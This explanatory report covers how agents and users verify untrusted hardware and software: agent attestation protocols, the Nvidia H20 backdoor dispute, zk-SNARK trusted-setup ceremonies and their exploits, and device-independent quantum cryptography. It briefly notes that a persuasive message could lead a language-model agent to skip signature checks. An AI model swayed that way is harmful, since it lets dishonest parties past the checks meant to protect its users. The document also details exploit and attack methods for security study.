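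A can protect itself by accepting reports only from chips on a list. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organizations, keeps a registry of chips and their locations. Members can visit a machine to confirm where it is, and a majority must approve each new entry. A then relies on the members' independence as well as on the chip's maker. This works for machines in data centres, but it excludes an agent whose operator keeps the computer at home. The owner's endorsement doesn't help with that machine either, since A doubts the owner. Someone who opens a device can steal any secret in it, which is one reason some physicists are developing checks that don't need a secret there.

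### Agents that attest to each other

Ordinary credentials are weaker than attestation. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid digital identity while running a compromised model on a tampered computer. Several proposals therefore have agents exchange attestations before they work together. In Omega, each agent includes its attested identity in its messages, so the others can check its whole software configuration before letting it join a task. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such systems, also describes CAEC, in which agents on an Arm processor can share protected memory once they have attested to each other. BlockA2A combines the chip's attestation of which code is running with a ledger of what that code did.

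If A and B both use Intel processors, both checks depend on Intel. CrossGuard lets protected programs on Intel and AMD chips attest to each other and records the attestations on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. *AI Identity* (2026), which reviews CrossGuard, describes this as mutual trust without shared trust infrastructure. But if A uses Intel and B uses AMD, A still has to accept AMD's root certificate to believe B, and B has to accept Intel's. If they then share a secret, a failure at either company could expose it. Using two makers gives A and B more independence only if both makers' chips have to confirm the same fact.

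Some designs use "attestation" for something much weaker. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, the program that runs the agent also compares the hashes. According to the paper, a signature would add nothing because no separate, untrusted party does the measuring. That is reasonable inside one organization, but it gives an outsider like A nothing to check. AEGIS, proposed for shared supercomputers in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), attests that an agent's observed actions stay within the limits of its authorized job. This addresses a weakness of code measurement, since an agent running the approved software can still behave badly. Its root of trust then includes whatever observes the actions.

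*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a comparison in which Hu and Rong distinguish six kinds of trust that agent protocols use. They cover A2A, a Google protocol through which agents delegate tasks to one another; AP2, a payment protocol; and ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The table applies their categories to A's question about B.

| Kind of trust | What A receives | Where A's checking stops |
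|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential that A can verify | Whoever issued it |
| Claim | B's description of itself | B |
| Proof | An attestation or a mathematical proof | The chip's maker, or the mathematics and the program that checks it |
| Stake | A deposit that B loses if caught cheating | Whoever decides that B cheated |
| Reputation | Ratings from B's earlier partners | The people who gave the ratings |
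| Constraint | Limits on what B is able to do | The software that enforces the limits |

Stake is the only one that works by making dishonesty expensive. Suppose B has deposited $10,000 and has a 20% chance of being caught. Cheating then costs B $2,000 on average, so it pays whenever B can gain more than that. A deposit large enough for small errands may be far too small for an agent that manages a company's money.

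*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes ERC-8004's registries for identity, reputation and validation. A validator can confirm an agent's work with a hardware attestation, with a mathematical proof about the model's calculation, or by repeating the work with a deposit at risk. The standard therefore has no single root of trust, and users have to find out what backs each entry, which in practice is often not much. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that many registered agents are placeholders, and calls early use "registration-heavy but operationally shallow".

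Whichever method A uses, it should not rely on its language model alone to do the checking. *Trust Without Trusting* cites a warning against this from Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues. A persuasive message might lead a language model to skip verifying a signature, which ordinary software can do the same way every time.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export restrictions (Caixin, *CX Briefing*, 2025). About two weeks before the summons, the Trump administration had allowed sales to resume.

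According to TRT World, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. The demand was not itself a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

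Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (report carried by CTV News). In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that building kill switches into chips would help hackers.

The regulator's public case was weak. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) mentions as context a bill, proposed by Representative Bill Foster in May, that would have required tracking functions in Nvidia's chips. If anything, the proposal suggests that the chips did not already have them. The claim about mature technology could simply mean that Nvidia knew how to build such functions. Nvidia's denial was also weak evidence, because a company that had installed a backdoor would probably deny it too.

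An engineer could have proved the accusation by locating or disabling an H20 remotely, without its owner's permission, in a test that others could repeat. Nvidia had no such simple way to prove its denial. It could have let Chinese engineers read the chip's design and the source code of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, then rebuild the firmware and compare some chips with the blueprint. The comparison alone would not have been enough, because an H20 with a backdoor in its design would have matched its blueprint, as the Shanghai Fudan card chip would have. Even a complete inspection would have covered only the current version of the firmware, and a later update could add a new function.

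Remote attestation could not have settled the matter, because the chain of trust ends at Nvidia. A report signed with a key that Nvidia certified is good evidence to someone who doubts the chip's operator, but not to someone who doubts Nvidia. Governments that wanted to use such chips to verify an AI agreement would have the same problem.

Chinese buyers could have reduced the risk without resolving the dispute by running the chips on an isolated network. A chip on such a network cannot report its location or receive a shutdown command over the internet, and its owner can record all the traffic it sends. Isolation would have blocked a trigger like the one King and colleagues built, which arrived in a network packet, but it would not have stopped a backdoor that waited for a certain date or for a pattern in the data the chip was processing.

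The regulator seems to have published no technical findings, and there seems to be no public account of what Nvidia submitted. So in 2026, as in August 2025, nobody had demonstrated the alleged backdoor in the H20, and outsiders could not check Nvidia's denial.

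## Setup ceremonies that need one honest participant, 2016 to 2026

Remote attestation depends on a secret that has to stay safe inside a chip for as long as anyone uses the chip. Some mathematical proofs also depend on a secret, but the people who create it need it only once and can then destroy it. They use it to produce public parameters, which everyone then uses to make and check proofs. Cryptographers call this a trusted setup, and it is safe only if nobody keeps the secret.

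The proofs are zk-SNARKs, which are short and quick to check, and which reveal nothing except that a claim is true. Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in 2016, uses them to let people hide a payment's sender, recipient and amount while proving that the payer had the money.

### Why a short proof needs a secret

A zk-SNARK turns a claim into a statement about polynomials, such as P(x) = 3x³ + 8x² + 2x + 6. The prover first commits to a polynomial by publishing a short value that is meant to fit no other. Many systems use public parameters of this form:

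g, g^τ, g^(τ²), g^(τ³), and so on

Here g is a public starting value and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the secret. The calculations use points on an elliptic curve, where raising g to a power is easy but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the power. People can therefore use these "powers of tau" without learning τ. To commit to P, the prover raises each parameter to the matching coefficient and multiplies the results:

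g⁶ × (g^τ)² × (g^(τ²))⁸ × (g^(τ³))³ = g^P(τ)

Suppose τ is 5 and someone has kept it. P(5) is 591, and the polynomial 3x³ + 8x² + x + 11 also gives 591 when x is 5, so both have the same commitment. That person can commit to one and later claim to have committed to the other. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair without τ.

The setup could instead use unrelated random values with no secret behind them, but *How do trusted setups work?* (Buterin, 2022) explains that this would make checking slow. Changing any value would change which polynomial a commitment stands for, so the checker has to take every value into account. In the powers of tau, the same factor links each parameter to the next, which lets a checker verify a claim in a few steps, however long the polynomial is.

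Someone who kept τ could make valid-looking proofs of false statements. In Zcash, they could create coins from nothing. *The Design of the Ceremony*, by Electric Coin Company, the firm that launched Zcash, explains that such a person could not steal other people's coins or see their payments. The company calls the secret "toxic waste".

### Multiplying secrets together

One person could choose τ, publish the parameters and promise to forget it, but everyone else would have to believe the promise. A ceremony divides the job among many people. Each participant takes the current parameters and picks a random number t. The participant then raises the first power of tau to t, the second to t², the third to t³ and so on. This turns g^τ into g^(τt) and g^(τ²) into g^((τt)²), which are correct parameters for the new secret τt. After n participants, the secret is the product of their shares:

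τ = t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ

In the example below, Ann, Ben and Cleo produce two parameters. They start with g = 2, and after each calculation they keep only the remainder on division by 23. This arithmetic stands in for the elliptic curve.

| Participant | Secret share | First parameter | Second parameter | Combined secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ann | 3 | 2³ → 8 | 2⁹ → 6 | 3 |
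| Ben | 2 | 8² → 18 | 6⁴ → 8 | 6 |
| Cleo | 5 | 18⁵ → 3 | 8²⁵ → 6 | 30 |

The final parameters are the remainders of 2³⁰ and 2⁹⁰⁰, although nobody in the ceremony saw the number 30. If Ann and Cleo combine their shares, they learn that the secret is 15 times Ben's share, which reveals nothing about the secret if Ben chose his share at random and destroyed it. Numbers this small would let them try every power, but a real ceremony uses numbers of more than 70 digits.

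Cleo could cheat by publishing parameters made from her share alone. To prevent this, each participant also publishes g^t as part of a proof. Anyone can then check the new parameters with a pairing, an operation e for which e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). If the old first parameter was g^6 and Cleo's share is 5, then e(g^6, g^5) must equal e(g^30, g), where g^30 is the new first parameter. If Cleo had discarded the earlier shares, they would differ. A similar comparison confirms that the second parameter is built from the square of the same secret.

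Nobody can check in this way that Cleo destroyed her share. Wang, Cohney and Bonneau write in *SoK* that this generally can't be proved, because people can copy digital data. Quantum methods could in theory prove it in special cases. Cryptographers therefore rely on the one-honest-participant assumption, that at least one contributor destroyed their share.

The one honest participant can be whoever needs the assurance. If A contributes a share and destroys it, A does not have to trust the other participants to be honest. Wang and colleagues describe "updatable" setups, which accept new contributions at any time. Two agents that distrust each other could therefore each add a share before relying on the parameters, though each would still depend on the computer that generated its share.

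### Six people, then 87, then thousands

Zcash held its first ceremony in October 2016. Zooko Wilcox, the company's chief executive, and five people he trusted took part from six different places. Each used a new computer that had never been on a network and had its radios removed. They carried messages between this computer and a second, connected one on write-once DVDs, so an intruder could not erase the evidence. Three of the six used names Wilcox had invented.

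IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story* is the journalist Morgen Peck's account of watching Wilcox's station, where she saw the team smash the memory chips and burn them in a fire pit. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had been sceptical of the ceremony, did his part while driving across British Columbia with the computer in a foil-lined box, and later burned the computer with a propane torch. During the ceremony, Peck's phone began playing sound from the operators' video call, which she had not joined. The first examination of the phone found no cause.

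The team kept almost every detail secret until after the ceremony, including the software. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist, objected that only the shares should have needed to be secret. Secrecy made attacks harder to prepare, but it also meant few people could look for mistakes. Wilcox admitted that the six could have faked everything, including the recordings, "as a stage-magic trick".

The 2016 method required the organizers to fix the participants in advance and could handle only a handful. *Scalable Multi-party Computation for zk-SNARK Parameters in the Random Beacon Model* (Bowe, Gabizon and Miers, 2017) introduced a method that let people join one at a time and then leave. Zcash used it for a larger ceremony between November 2017 and April 2018. The website Stealth Cloud puts the number of participants at 87, and Coin Bureau's *What is the ZCash Ceremony?* puts it at about 90. The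 2017 security proof assumed a public random value that nobody could predict or influence. *Snarky Ceremonies* (Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, 2021) proved a simplified version of the method secure without such a value.

The cryptocurrency network Ethereum ran a far larger ceremony in 2023 to prepare for an upgrade, receiving 141,416 contributions in 208 days (Ethereum Foundation, 2024). Contributors had to log in with a GitHub account or an Ethereum address that had already sent some transactions, but many contributions came from people who each controlled several linked addresses. Extra contributions do no harm, since each multiplies in another random number, but a thousand contributions from one person provide only one chance of an honest participant.

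### What the numbers are worth

*Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation*, a 2026 proposal, follows the usual reasoning that an attacker succeeds only if every contribution in a round is exposed or controlled by the attacker, and calls that an "extreme case". How likely it is depends on whether the participants fail independently.

Suppose each participant has a one in two chance, a pessimistic figure, of keeping their share or losing it to a thief, and that these failures are independent. The chance that all n participants fail is (1/2)^n. If there is also a chance c that a single flaw exposes everyone's share, the total chance of failure is c + (1 − c)(1/2)^n. The table uses c = 1 in 1,000.

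| Participants | All fail, independently | All fail, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 87 | about 6 in 10^27 | 0.1% |
| 141,416 | about 1 in 10^42,570 | 0.1% |

As with the five parties in the first section, adding people soon stops helping, but using different tools reduces the risk further. If participants use three unrelated sets of software, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. The ceremony gets this protection only if at least one honest person used each set.

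By this measure, the six participants of 2016 were close to a single participant. Todd argued in *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing* that they had all run the same software from the same DVD, which included hundreds of megabytes of prebuilt Linux binaries that nobody could realistically examine. They had also used a Rust compiler released the day before, without knowing how it was built. The build instructions asked for the latest stable Rust instead of a particular version, so a later rebuild could give different results.

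The foil-lined box and the lack of a network would not have protected against an infected compiler, which could have made the program choose shares that the attacker already knew. The attacker would then not have needed to get anything out of the room. Todd found no evidence that this had happened, but he complained that nobody could tell whether it had.

Ethereum's organizers tried to avoid this weakness. They paid for two audits, and people could take part through the ceremony's web page or any of seven downloadable programs, written in five programming languages. The programs were less varied than this suggests, since four of the seven used the same library, blst, for elliptic curve arithmetic. Fourteen groups made special contributions, some with their own sources of randomness, including a chemical explosion and a tower for throwing dice. The company Cryptosat made the first special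 contribution aboard a satellite (Ethereum Foundation, 2023).

Unusual sources of randomness also protect against a flaw in the chips. If every participant had relied on a sabotaged random number generator like the one Becker and colleagues designed, with only 32 unpredictable bits, an attacker could have guessed each share separately and checked the guesses against the g^t that each participant publishes. For 141,416 shares, that would take at most about 6 × 10^14 guesses, which a well-funded attacker could manage. One honest person who threw dice instead, and whose computer used the result faithfully, would have defeated the attack.

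### A mistake in the recipe

On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the Zcash company, found that people could counterfeit Zcash even if all six participants in the 2016 setup had destroyed their shares. The 2014 paper whose proof system Zcash used had a mistake in its setup instructions, which produced extra values that honest provers did not need. A cheat could use these values to get around one of the checks and turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another.

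According to Electric Coin Company (2019), the parameters in the Zcash software left these values out, but the ceremony transcript, which the company had published shortly after launch, included them. Anyone who had downloaded the transcript could have made false proofs.

At first, only four people at the company knew about the flaw. They removed the transcript from the internet and let others believe that someone had deleted it by accident. They then replaced the proof system in an upgrade that took effect on 28 October 2018, and disclosed the flaw on 5 February 2019. The company found no sign of counterfeiting. The total value in the hidden part of Zcash had never fallen below zero, as it might have if people had withdrawn more coins than had been put in. This is limited evidence, because a counterfeiter could have withdrawn fewer coins without pushing the total below zero.

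Nobody has shown that the 2016 ceremony failed, but its participants followed instructions that contained a mistake. The 2014 system had no security proof of its own and relied mainly on its similarity to an earlier system. A reviewer had found a different mistake in 2015, and the company did not find this one when it tried to write a proof. Groth16, which replaced the 2014 system, had several independent proofs.

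### Two setups that nobody finished

Groth16 needs a two-stage setup. Many projects can share the first stage, which produces powers of tau. The second stage fits the parameters to one project's rules, and it also needs an honest participant. In early 2026 two projects, Veil and Foom, lost money because they skipped the contributions to the second stage.

zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains the attack. A proof consists of three values A, B and C, and the checker tests whether

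e(A, B) = e(α, β) × e(V, γ) × e(C, δ)

V represents the public facts of the claim, and α, β, γ and δ are public parameters. The setup software first gives γ and δ the same placeholder value, and the second stage should randomize δ. If nobody randomizes it, an attacker can choose C to be the inverse of V, so the last two terms cancel. Setting A to α and B to β then makes the two sides equal, and the checker accepts any claim.

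An attacker used this to take 2.9 ether, the whole balance of a Veil pool, in 29 withdrawals. The loss at Foom was much larger, but accounts of it differ. zkSecurity attributes it to well-meaning hackers who removed about $1.4 million before criminals could. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) describes an attack, puts the loss at $2.26 million, and says well-meaning hackers stepped in later. Both blame the same error. zkSecurity calls these the first known exploits of such proof systems in live use. Neither setup had any participants, so neither exploit involved a participant who had kept a secret.

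### Proofs without a secret

Some proof systems use a transparent setup, in which everyone derives the parameters from a public value, usually with a hash function, so nobody ever holds a dangerous secret. Wang and colleagues consider this obviously safer. Developers still choose trusted setups because the proofs are smaller and quicker to make and check. A Groth16 proof, for example, takes up 128 bytes.

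| Proof system | Secret to destroy | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | One for each set of rules | An honest participant in each stage, hard elliptic curve problems | Very short proofs, quick checks |
| Plonk | One that many sets of rules can share | One honest participant, hard elliptic curve problems | Short proofs, quick checks |
| Halo 2, as Zcash uses it | None | Hard elliptic curve problems | Longer proofs or slower checks |
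| STARKs | None | A sound hash function | Longer proofs or slower checks |

STARKs combine commitments with checks at random points (OtterSec, 2026). Buterin noted that a quantum computer could one day break everything based on elliptic curves, which would leave hash-based proofs as the alternative.

None of these assumptions covers mistakes in the rules that the proof enforces. In May 2022 Zcash opened Orchard, a new pool for hidden payments, which uses Halo 2 and so needed no ceremony. On 29 May 2026 Taylor Hornby, a security engineer, found with the help of an AI model that one of Orchard's rules was too loose, so a payment could include false numbers and still pass. He wrote a program that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a test network. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026), Zcash's developers shut the pool on 2 June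 and reopened it with corrected rules a day later.

Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026) quotes Josh Swihart, who runs one of the development teams, as saying that the fault lay in "the handwritten rules", not the cryptography. The people who disclosed the flaw thought it unlikely that anyone had exploited it, because experts had missed it for four years. But nobody can prove this, because the pool hides payments. Crypto Valley Journal's *ZEC crash* (2026) reports that the price of Zcash fell by more than 40% after the disclosure.

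## Security that rests on physics, tested in the laboratory since 2022

Attestation fails if someone extracts a key from a chip, and a setup ceremony fails if every participant keeps a share. In both cases, outsiders may never find out. Physicists have developed a test for two devices that doesn't require knowing what is inside them. It works because devices that follow instructions prepared in advance cannot produce certain patterns of answers. A protocol is device-independent if its security follows from such patterns.

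The main application is quantum key distribution. Two people, usually called Alice and Bob, use quantum particles to produce a secret key, a string of random bits for encrypting messages. Companies already sell equipment for this, but buyers have to trust the seller and its specifications. *Experimental device-independent quantum key distribution between distant users* (Zhang, van Leent and colleagues, 2021) points out that some of these devices are easy to hack from outside through physical features that the original security analysis ignored.

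### A game for two devices

The physicist John Bell devised the first such test in 1964. Most experiments now use a version published in 1969 by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, called CHSH after their initials. It works like a game in which Alice and Bob each give their own device a random question, 0 or 1. Each device answers 0 or 1 without learning the other's question. The devices win if their answers match, except when both questions are 1, when they win if the answers differ.

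The maker could load any plan into the devices beforehand, but no plan wins every time. To always win when Alice is asked question 0, Bob's device must give the same answer to both of his questions, because both answers have to match hers. To always win when she is asked question 1, his device must give two different answers, because hers has to match his answer to question 0 and differ from his answer to question 1. Every plan therefore loses on at least one of the four combinations of questions, and the best plans win 75% of the time. Switching between plans can't raise that rate, because no single plan exceeds it.

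Quantum devices can win more often by measuring pairs of entangled particles, which give related results that separate instructions in each particle could not produce. With suitable measurement angles, the devices win about 85.4% of the time, the most that quantum theory allows. Each answer on its own still looks like a coin toss, so Alice and Bob cannot use the particles to send messages.

Physicists usually convert the share of rounds won, *w*, into a score, S = 4(2*w* − 1). Plans made in advance can score at most 2, and the quantum limit is about 2.83. Zhang's team in Munich prepared atoms whose answers should differ for three combinations of questions and match for the fourth. This is the same game with one side's answers reversed.

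| The answers should | Won | Lost | Won minus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | 80% | 20% | 0.599 |
| Differ | 83% | 17% | 0.664 |
| Differ | 85% | 15% | 0.697 |
| Match | 81% | 19% | 0.618 |

Adding the last column gives a score of 2.578.

### Why even the maker cannot know the answers

Anyone who knew all the answers in advance could write them down as a plan, and no plan scores above 2. A higher score therefore shows that nobody knew them all, not even the company that built the devices. Quantum theory also limits an outsider's chance of guessing Alice's answer to at most ½ + ½√(2 − S²/4), where S is the score. That is 100% at a score of 2, about 78% at 2.6, and 50%, no better than a coin toss, at the highest score quantum theory allows.

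Alice and Bob turn the answers into a key in four steps:

1. They play many rounds. A random selection are test rounds, and in the others they use settings for which their answers should almost always agree.
2. They calculate the score from the test rounds and stop if it is too low.
3. Alice sends Bob a short message that lets him correct the answers that differ from hers.
4. They shorten the result to remove whatever an outsider might know.

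The last step can remove almost all of an outsider's knowledge of the bits. Suppose an outsider has a 75% chance of guessing each bit correctly, independently of the others. Alice and Bob replace every ten bits with one bit that records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The outsider's chance of guessing the new bit correctly is only 50.05%.

### From idea to proof

Artur Ekert proposed using Bell's theorem to protect keys in 1991. In 1998 Dominic Mayers and Andrew Yao proposed that users could check a quantum source from its own statistics, and Zhang and colleagues credit them with introducing the device-independent approach. In 2007 Antonio Acín and colleagues considered an eavesdropper with full quantum abilities. A rigorous proof followed in 2009, but it assumed that the devices behaved identically and independently in every round (McKague, 2009). McKague's *Device independent quantum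 key distribution secure against coherent attacks* allowed the particles to vary but still required devices without memory.

A buyer cannot check that a sealed device has no memory. Some proofs avoided this problem by using a separate, isolated device for every measurement, which would be impractical for a million rounds. In 2014 Umesh Vazirani and Thomas Vidick proved that two devices are enough, even if they remember earlier rounds, and that the protocol can tolerate some noise. Later proofs gave better guarantees for experiments of realistic length. The guaranteed randomness grows in proportion to the number of rounds, minus a correction that grows with the square root of that number. In a short experiment the correction can cancel all the guaranteed randomness, so researchers often report the rate for an infinitely long experiment instead.

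### Three experiments in 2022

Three groups announced experiments in autumn 2021 and published them in 2022. Nadlinger, Drmota and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental quantum key distribution certified by Bell's theorem*, used two strontium ions in Oxford. Zhang's team used two rubidium atoms in separate laboratories. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), in *Photonic verification of device-independent quantum key distribution against collective attacks*, used pairs of photons.

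| Experiment | Distance | Score | Rounds and time | Finished key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, ions | 2 m | 2.677, in a separate run | 1.5 million in about 8 hours | 95,628 bits |
| Munich, atoms | 400 m | 2.578 | 3,342 in 75 hours | None |
| USTC, photons | Up to 220 m of fibre | 2.047 | 1.44 billion in about 12 minutes | None |

Only the Oxford group completed the whole protocol. Alice and Bob had to start with a shared secret of about 1.2 million bits, partly to prove that their messages were genuine. The protocol used up 256 of these bits and left the rest reusable, so it extended an existing secret instead of creating one from nothing. The Munich group estimated that an infinitely long run would yield 0.07 secret bits per round.

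Photons are fast but easily lost, and dishonest devices can exploit missing answers. The maker could load both devices with the same guess about Alice's next question. If the guess is wrong, Alice's device reports its particle as lost. If it is right, Bob's device can use it to give the winning answer. The guess is wrong half the time, and if those rounds are discarded, the devices win all the others. Physicists call this the detection loophole and close it by counting every round.

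The Oxford and Munich experiments waited for a signal that an entangled pair was ready before choosing the questions, so lost photons slowed them down but left no questions unanswered. The USTC team counted a missing photon as an answer, which required very efficient detection. It detected about 87.5% of the photons, just above the 86.2% its method needed, but to do so it left out the random choice of questions. It also assumed that the devices had no memory. The experiment showed that photons can reach the necessary score, but anyone using the equipment against a dishonest maker would also need random questions and protection against devices with memory.

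### Longer distances in 2026

As of January 2026, only one experiment had produced a key, according to *Towards Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution with Photonic Devices* (Lanore, Valcarce et al., 2026). The following month, two other USTC groups reported much longer links. *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) describes a link between two rubidium atoms, and *A building block of quantum repeaters for scalable quantum networks* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) describes one between two calcium ions. In September, *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km* (Meiers, Haen et al., 2026), from Saarland University in Germany, reported a link with an ion at one end and only a photon detector at the other.

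| Experiment | Fibre | Score | Rounds and time | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USTC, atoms | 11 km | 2.612 | 1.2 million in 624 hours | Estimated 135,300 bits |
| USTC, ions | 10 km | 2.576 | 405,145 in 386 hours | 1,917 bits |
| Saarland, ion and photon | 25 km | 2.75 | 10,908 in about 4 days | None claimed |

SciTechDaily's *Quantum Internet Takes Shape With 100 km Secure Transmission Milestone* (2026) carried the university's announcement of secure communication over 100 kilometres. Both USTC groups measured scores well above 2 at about that distance, but neither produced a key there, and they only calculated that an infinitely long run would yield one. The ion group had recorded only 2,799 rounds at 101 km. The fibre was wound on spools, and both of Lu's atoms were in the same laboratory.

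These systems are slow. Lu and colleagues estimated an average of 0.06 bits per second, and the ion group's 1,917 bits are enough for seven of the 256-bit keys that ordinary encryption often uses.

Meiers and colleagues did not claim device-independent security, because they used the same data to tune their analysis and to measure its performance. They also discarded 62% of the rounds after choosing Alice's setting, because the ion was not in one of the two states that count as answers. They checked that this happened equally often for every setting, but the cheating devices described above would pass that check.

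Light loss remains a major obstacle over long distances, according to *Certification of quantum correlations at arbitrary distances through routed Bell tests* (Sekatski, Pauwels and colleagues, 2026). In a routed test, a switch sends some particles to a nearby device and others to a distant one, so a strong result close to the source can support a weaker one far away.

### Random numbers for the public

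A Bell test can also produce public random numbers. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) describes CURBy, a service run by the University of Colorado Boulder that does this. In its first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded, and each success produced 512 random bits. Lottery organizers could use these bits, and so could cryptographers who need a public value that nobody could have predicted, like the one in the 2017 proof for Zcash's larger ceremony.

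The score shows that the devices' answers were unpredictable, but ordinary computers turn those answers into the final bits and could tamper with them. The operators therefore record each step in linked chains of hashes, so that people can detect later changes. The public still has to trust that the operators ran the test. Anyone who knows both questions can write down winning answers by hand, so a high score in a published record is convincing only if the questions were secret from the devices.

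### Sealed rooms, honest computers and free choice

Nadlinger and colleagues list four remaining assumptions. Quantum theory must be correct. Alice and Bob must be able to stop information leaking from their laboratories, choose their questions privately and at random, and rely on their ordinary computers.

They consider isolation arguably the most critical of these in practice, and the speed-of-light limit cannot replace it. If the devices are far enough apart, neither can receive the other's question before it answers, but a hidden transmitter could still send the answers to the maker a moment later, which would make the key worthless. The Oxford and Lu experiments did not place the devices that far apart. The Oxford group moved each ion away from the lens that connected it to the fibre before measuring it, and Lu's team used filters that let through less than a ten-millionth of the stray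 light. The security of their keys therefore depends on shielding that somebody has to inspect.

A random number generator chooses the questions, and somebody has to make that too. If it contained a trojan like the one Becker and colleagues designed, the devices' maker could predict the questions and program the devices to win every round. The USTC ion group took its random numbers from earlier Bell experiments, but those experiments also needed random questions.

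The ordinary computers record the answers, calculate the score and hold the finished key. A corrupt one could report a high score however the devices performed, or simply send out the key. All the earlier problems with compilers, processors and foundries therefore apply to the computers on both sides, even though the quantum devices don't have to be trusted.

### Devices that remember yesterday's key

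Most buyers would want to use their devices more than once, but *Memory Attacks on Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography* (Barrett, Colbeck and Kent, 2012; journal version 2013) showed that reuse can expose old keys. On the first day, the devices follow the protocol and secretly store their answers. On the second day, they replace a few answers with bits of the first day's key. Alice and Bob publicly announce some of their answers to calculate the score, and the maker reads the stolen bits from those announcements. If the devices replace only a few answers, the false ones look like ordinary noise.

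Encrypting the announced answers stops this leak, but a device can also send information by failing. Suppose the stored bits are 101, which is 5 in binary. The device adds two and produces poor results on day 7, so anyone who notices that Alice and Bob have no new key that day learns the bits. Sending ten bits this way could take almost three years if the devices run once a day, but nobody would notice the leak until it was too late.

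Alice may also use her device with several people. If she is a merchant who exchanges a key with a customer on Monday, the device's maker can pose as another customer on Tuesday and receive Monday's secrets. Destroying or locking away used devices would prevent all these attacks but would be expensive. *Quantum Complementarity Approach to Device-Independent Security* (2021) describes a complete solution as an open question.

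*Foiling covert channels and malicious classical post-processing units in quantum key distribution* (Curty and Lo, 2017; journal version 2019) proposes buying equipment from several suppliers. For example, Alice and Bob might have three pairs of quantum devices, with each pair producing 1,000 bits. They join these into 3,000 bits, then shorten them to 2,000, which removes everything that one corrupt pair could know. They also divide the calculations among several ordinary computers, none of which ever holds the whole key. This works if fewer than a third of each person's computers are corrupt, so each person needs at least four to tolerate one corrupt computer.

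Unlike the Bell test, the proposal covers ordinary computers as well as quantum devices. But it brings back the assumption of independence, which would fail if the suppliers conspired or shared a corrupt processor or foundry.

### Fingerprints made by manufacturing

Other methods use the physical properties of the computer itself. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose outputs depend on tiny accidental variations in manufacturing. In one common design, two signals race through 64 stages, and each bit of a 64-bit input determines whether their paths cross or run straight at one stage. The output is 0 or 1 depending on which signal arrives first. Two chips with the same blueprint give different outputs because their wires and transistors differ slightly.

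Someone records the chip's answers to a set of questions before it leaves their hands. They later identify the chip by its answers, using each question only once. The chip does not have to store a manufacturer-installed key, so an attacker finds none in its memory. There are 2^64 possible questions, too many for an attacker to copy out all the answers.

An attacker doesn't need all of them, though. The time difference between the two signals is roughly the sum of the differences at each stage, so a program can estimate the difference at each stage from examples. Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues reported in 2010 that after less than a second of training on about 18,000 questions and answers, their program predicted the answers of a simulated 64-stage circuit with 99.9% accuracy. Designers responded by combining the answers of several circuits, which requires an attacker to collect many more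 examples, but Rührmair's team also imitated versions that combined up to six. Later researchers copied another kind of fingerprint, based on how memory cells settle when a chip is switched on, by physically altering a second chip.

Fingerprints also depend on the honesty of the chip's manufacturer, which could replace the racing signals with a circuit that calculates random-looking answers from a number known to the manufacturer. Even a genuine fingerprint only identifies the chip that is answering, and B could leave that chip intact and run a different program on it.

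### Leaving malware no room

*Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) describes a method intended to ensure that an untrusted computer starts with exactly the contents its user has chosen, and no hidden malware. The method doesn't rely on a secret in the machine, a special security chip, or any assumption about how much computing power an attacker has.

A trusted device next to the computer, called the verifier, chooses the contents of the computer's entire memory and a random calculation that uses every part of them. The computer must return the correct result within a set time. For example, if the memory holds 3, 1 and 4 and the random number is 2, the calculation might be 3 + 1 × 2 + 4 × 2² = 21. Malware stored in place of the 4 has nowhere else to keep that number, and rebuilding it would take extra instructions and make the answer late. The real calculation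 mixes in more random numbers so malware can't save space by compressing the contents. Gligor and Woo proved how much memory and time the calculation needs, using a mathematical model of a processor.

The method requires random numbers from outside the computer and exact specifications of its main chips and device controllers, the small processors that run parts such as the disk. A hidden block of memory or an undocumented faster instruction would give malware the room or time it needs to escape detection, so the user relies on the manufacturer's description of the machine. *TrustCheckpoints* (2025) also uses timing to expose malware in the small computers that run industrial and medical equipment.

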